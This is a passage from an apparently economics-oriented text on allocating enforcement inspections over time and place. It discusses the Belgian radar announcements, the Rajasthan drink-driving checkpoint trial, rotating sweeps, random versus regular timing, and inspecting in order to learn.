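The best plan is to check at a rate of 25% on two days in five. Up to a 20% risk of inspection, each extra percentage point deters more traders than the last, so it is better to concentrate checks on the same days. Above 20%, each extra point deters fewer, and eventually it is better to cover more days. An authority able to sustain an average rate of 30% would do better to spread its checks evenly, which would leave only 10% of traders cheating.

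Concentrating checks can help where the curve of cheating against risk is concave, meaning that cheating falls more and more steeply as risk rises. By mixing days at two levels of risk, the authority can bring average cheating to any point on the straight line between them, which lies below the curve. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that two levels are almost always enough. The lower level need not be zero, and they criticise Lazear for considering only plans that leave the remaining days unchecked. If a very small risk is enough to deter a few traders, some checks on ordinary days may be worth keeping.

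The same reasoning suggests that if the authority in the table could afford to check 15% of days, it should keep the risk at 25% and extend the sweep from 40% of days to 60%.

In the Lyon bus game, concentrating the checks seemed to increase fare-dodging. This is consistent with the theory, which also implies that the checks should have been spread out, because the average rate of checks was already above the deterrence threshold. But the theory does not account for people learning how to evade checks, which may be why frequent inspections did no better than infrequent ones in Chile. It also assumes that people cannot move from the checked group to the unchecked one.

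### Radar checks on Belgian motorways

The police in the Belgian province of East Flanders announced some of their speed checks in newspapers, on the radio and online. Each announcement named a stretch of motorway and a period of about six hours, but not the radar's exact position or the direction it would face. The police fixed the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated it fairly mechanically, so they were not reacting to bad weather or a spell of fast driving. Drivers could avoid an announced stretch only by taking slow country roads.

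Eeckhout and colleagues used radar records from 2000 to mid-2003. In an announced six-hour period, the radar usually ran for about three hours and covered one of two directions, so a driver's chance of being checked was about 25%, compared with 1 to 2% at other times. Announcements reduced the number of drivers going fast enough for a ticket by 5 to 16% on one motorway, 8 to 19% on another and 2 to 9% on a short third one, depending on the statistical model. The published standard errors understate the uncertainty in these estimates, because they appear to treat more than five million cars as separate evidence although the radar recorded them in only 1,238 sessions.

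The response was small for such a large increase in risk, since most drivers who sped on ordinary days would also have sped on announced ones. Speeding did not fall on other roads on announced days, which suggests that the announcements worked because drivers learned where the risk was, not because they became more aware of radar in general.

The police's behaviour fits the theory quite well. Between 2000 and 2002, the number of tickets they could process more than doubled. The share of periods with announced checks rose from about 1% to 6%, while the risk within those periods stayed near 25%. But the police could have produced the same pattern by running the radar more often for its usual three hours, without considering the best rate.

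The data also don't show that concentrating the checks reduced speeding overall. Drivers faced only two levels of risk, so nobody knows how they would have behaved at the levels in between. In 2002 the average risk was roughly 3%. If drivers respond as much to a known risk of 3% as to one of 25%, the police would have done far better to spread their checks evenly. Eeckhout and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly test the shape of the curve relating speeding to risk, although their case for concentration depends on it.

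### Rotating short sweeps

Sherman favoured concentration for a different reason. He wanted police to move on after a short sweep and benefit from the residual deterrence. As Eeckhout and colleagues note, he recommended publicising the start of a sweep and keeping the withdrawal secret. In his account, offenders overestimate the risk after the police have gone, whereas Belgian drivers could have known the actual risk and still slowed down.

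Suppose one team of inspectors visits each of ten streets for three days in every thirty, so the true inspection rate on each street is 10%. The shopkeeper from the earlier example, who treats the rate as constant, stays honest for about a week after the first sweep. By the start of the next sweep, her estimate is back to 10%, but it is now based on four times as much experience.

| Sweep | Estimated risk just after it | Quiet days before cheating, threshold 20% | Quiet days before cheating, threshold 12% |
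|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31% | 8 | 21 |
| Second | 16% | Never stops | 16 |
| Third | 14% | Never stops | 11 |
| Fourth | 13% | Never stops | 6 |
| Fifth | 12% | Never stops | 1 |
| Sixth | 12% | Never stops | Never stops |

A second sweep therefore has no effect on her, and even a trader with a threshold of 12% ignores the sixth. Both have learned the true average, which is too low to deter them. Sherman warned that the bluff could stop working if police used it too often. The authority can slow this down by moving to streets it has never swept, but each move adds to its start-up costs, and it will eventually run out of new streets.

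Rotation works better on people who judge the risk from recent events. In the earlier recency example, the shopkeeper cheats after five quiet days, whether they follow the first sweep or the tenth. The case for repeated rotation therefore depends on how much weight people give to old evidence, and the results from China and Lyon conflict on this.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that compared concentrated checks with checks spread over several roads. It involved 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Before the stations were assigned, each police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Stations with fixed checkpoints used only the best place, on the best day of the week. Others moved between all three places on random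 days, and 76 stations ran no campaign. The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months. Drivers had rarely encountered a breathalyser before the trial.

The researchers counted accidents across each station's whole area, so the campaign would not look successful if accidents had only moved to other roads within it. The table shows changes in the daily number of night-time accidents and deaths during the campaign and the 90 days after it. The percentages and 95% intervals come from the published estimates and standard errors.

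| Outcome at night | Fixed checkpoints | Rotating checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | −8% (−31% to +15%) | −35% (−58% to −13%) |
| Deaths | −22% (−55% to +11%) | −36% (−75% to +4%) |

The difference between the two strategies is statistically significant for accidents (p = 0.013) but not for deaths (p = 0.49). The abstract gives smaller figures for rotating checkpoints, 17% for accidents and 25% for deaths, but in the main text these are the average effects across both strategies.

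In the areas with rotating checkpoints, accidents were down as much in the 90 days after the campaign as during it. This looks like an unusually long residual effect, but the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval for the change just includes a complete return to normal. The researchers also asked every station to hold one last checkpoint after the campaign, always at the second-best place. Officers at stations that had rotated their checkpoints caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than officers at control stations. This is more direct evidence, but only about half of all the stations carried out the last check.

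Drivers seem to have avoided the fixed checkpoints. At stations that used them, officers caught about 0.5 fewer drunk drivers per night for each extra weekly checkpoint, compared with an average catch of 1.3. At rotating stations, more frequent checks made little difference. If the lower catch at fixed checkpoints meant that fewer people were driving drunk, accidents should have fallen more clearly. Drivers in Rajasthan could apparently switch roads more easily than drivers in Belgium, so the main condition for concentrating checks was not met there.

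Around fixed checkpoints, drunk driving also fell on the second road, where the police had not been checking, and the estimates imply that it took 39 days to return to its earlier level. Simple displacement does not explain this fall. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who saw a checkpoint on the first road expected others on the second, and went to the third instead. This explanation comes from their model of drivers' beliefs, since nobody measured drunk driving on the third road in those areas.

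Two other features of the trial make it harder to say why rotation worked. The fixed checkpoints were always on the same weekday as well as in the same place, so drivers could also have changed the day they drank. And with two rotating checkpoints a week, roughly a third fewer cars and motorcycles passed the main site. Drunk drivers made up perhaps 2 to 3% of traffic, so many sober people must have stayed away too. Fewer cars on the road at night could reduce accidents even if the remaining drivers drank as much as before.

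### How long should a campaign last?

Banerjee and colleagues also used their data to simulate campaigns that the police had not tried. They gave each campaign 20 checkpoints and searched for the duration and the division of checkpoints between roads that would reduce drunk driving most over 120 days.

| What drivers believe | Advance warning | Best length | Share of checks on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
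|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs estimated from the trial | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| Beliefs estimated from the trial | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Accurate beliefs about police strategy | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Accurate beliefs about police strategy | Yes | More than 22 days | 5% to 95% | 100% |

According to the estimates, drivers at first thought a campaign had about an even chance of ending within three nights, and they were slow to change their minds. Police therefore had to keep reappearing on roads where nobody expected them. Drivers who already know that campaigns last 20 days will stay sober for much longer after seeing one checkpoint. In that case, police should concentrate on the busiest road for drunk driving, to reveal the campaign to as many people as possible at once.

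The recommendation therefore changes from a long, dispersed campaign to a short, concentrated one only because of what drivers believe. The trial provides some evidence about beliefs at the start of a first campaign, but none about a population used to regular campaigns, and it did not test advance warnings.

The predicted falls of 97% and 100% are not believable as forecasts. In the model, meeting a checkpoint is so unpleasant that a risk of one in 10,000 would deter almost everyone who knew about it, which means nearly any campaign would work once people had heard of it. The estimate behind this is barely larger than its standard error. The experimental comparison of fixed and rotating checkpoints does not depend on this estimate and deserves more weight.

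### Predictable or random visits

An authority must also choose the timing of visits to a single firm. It could inspect every tenth day or, at the same average cost, inspect each day with a probability of 10%. Under the first plan, the firm is safe from inspection for nine days after a visit, while under the second the risk is the same every day.

Unannounced visits can still be predictable. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied American nursing homes, where inspectors arrive without warning but follow a roughly regular schedule. The homes reduced their effort just after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern. Researchers have measured the harm from predictable timing in this setting, but they have not measured most of the quantities in the allocation models.

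Whether inspections should be random depends on their purpose. In 2020 the economists Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied an authority that commits itself to a schedule and inspects both to motivate a firm and to learn the quality of what it produces. They found that if motivation matters most, inspections should come at random with a constant probability, so that the firm never has a safe period. If information matters most, inspections should come at regular intervals, because the authority's knowledge goes out of date gradually and it would learn little from a second visit the next day.

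Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, found that the best timing also depends on what the inspected person's effort achieves. In their model, a principal inspects an agent working on a long project and fires him if he is shirking. Random inspections are best if hard work mainly prevents disasters, and regular ones if it mainly brings success sooner.

A simplified example, in which the agent either works or shirks throughout, shows why. It compares one inspection in week 10 with one that is equally likely to come in week 1 or week 19.

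- **Work prevents disasters.** The project is safe if the agent works, but has a 10% chance of collapsing each week if he shirks. A shirker's project survives to face the inspection 35% of the time if it comes in week 10, and 52% of the time if its date is random. The random inspection therefore catches more shirkers for the same cost.
- **Work brings success.** The project has a 10% chance of succeeding each week if the agent works, and goes on indefinitely if he shirks. Both inspections are certain to catch a shirker. But if he works, the principal has to pay for the inspection only 35% of the time if it is due in week 10, compared with 52% if its date is random. The fixed date is cheaper.

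Pollution control, food hygiene and workplace safety mostly aim to prevent harm, so random timing works better for them under this theory. A researcher developing a new drug is closer to the second case. But the result assumes that a disaster or a success ends the relationship, and that the agent loses his job if he is caught. A shopkeeper who pays a fine and reopens the next morning fits neither condition well.

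### Checking in order to learn

An authority may also have to find out how much cheating there is to deter. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, consider an inspector facing opportunities to cheat that come and go, such as a tax loophole. If she catches someone using the loophole, she knows that it is open. Each check that finds nothing makes it less likely that the loophole is open, but if she stops checking, she learns nothing more.

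Suppose the loophole switches between open and closed at a rate of 10% a month, so it is open half the time. While open, it causes one offence a month, which costs the inspector 1 unless she stops it. Checking everything costs her 0.4 a month. We assume for now that offenders don't react to her. The table compares three ways of using her records, and the last row is calculated for an inspector who cares about the distant future as much as the present.

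| How she uses her records | Chance of an open loophole at which she cuts back | Checking after that | Average loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | Never cuts back | 100% | 0.40 |
| Compares only today's costs and benefits | 40% | 8% | 0.40 |
| Also counts what she will learn | About 22% | About 33% | About 0.34 |

The second inspector gains nothing from her data. She cuts back once her estimate of the chance that the loophole is open falls to 40%, but at that point the money she saves on checks equals what she loses through missed offences. She would gain from cutting back only if her estimate fell further, and it doesn't because she has stopped collecting evidence. The third inspector keeps checking for longer and then continues at a low level, in case the loophole has reopened.

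Che and colleagues then let offenders choose how often to offend, while the inspector cannot commit to a plan. An inspector who also wants information is willing to check at a lower offence rate than in the ordinary inspection game, so there are fewer offences in equilibrium. Wanting information therefore partly makes up for being unable to commit. This is a reason for an authority ending a sweep to keep a few inspectors at work instead of withdrawing them all.

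The advantage of concentrated checks disappears if offenders can see the same record of detections as the inspector. They then know when she is likely to cut back, and they offend more at those times. In the model, her losses are then the same under all three approaches. An authority that publishes every violation as it finds it may therefore lose some of this benefit, although publicity about penalties can deter people in other ways. Complaints and whistleblowers weaken the argument for constant checking, because they can show that a problem has returned while no inspector is looking.

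No experiment has yet tested whether inspectors who value information deter more offences. Che and colleagues mention New York's search for illegally divided homes, which are a serious fire risk. When the city began using data to choose which buildings to inspect, the share of inspections that led to an order to vacate rose from 13% to more than 70%. The city had become much better at finding dangerous buildings, but this figure cannot show whether landlords were illegally dividing fewer homes. It also gives no information about buildings that looked safe in the data, unless inspectors visited some of those too.
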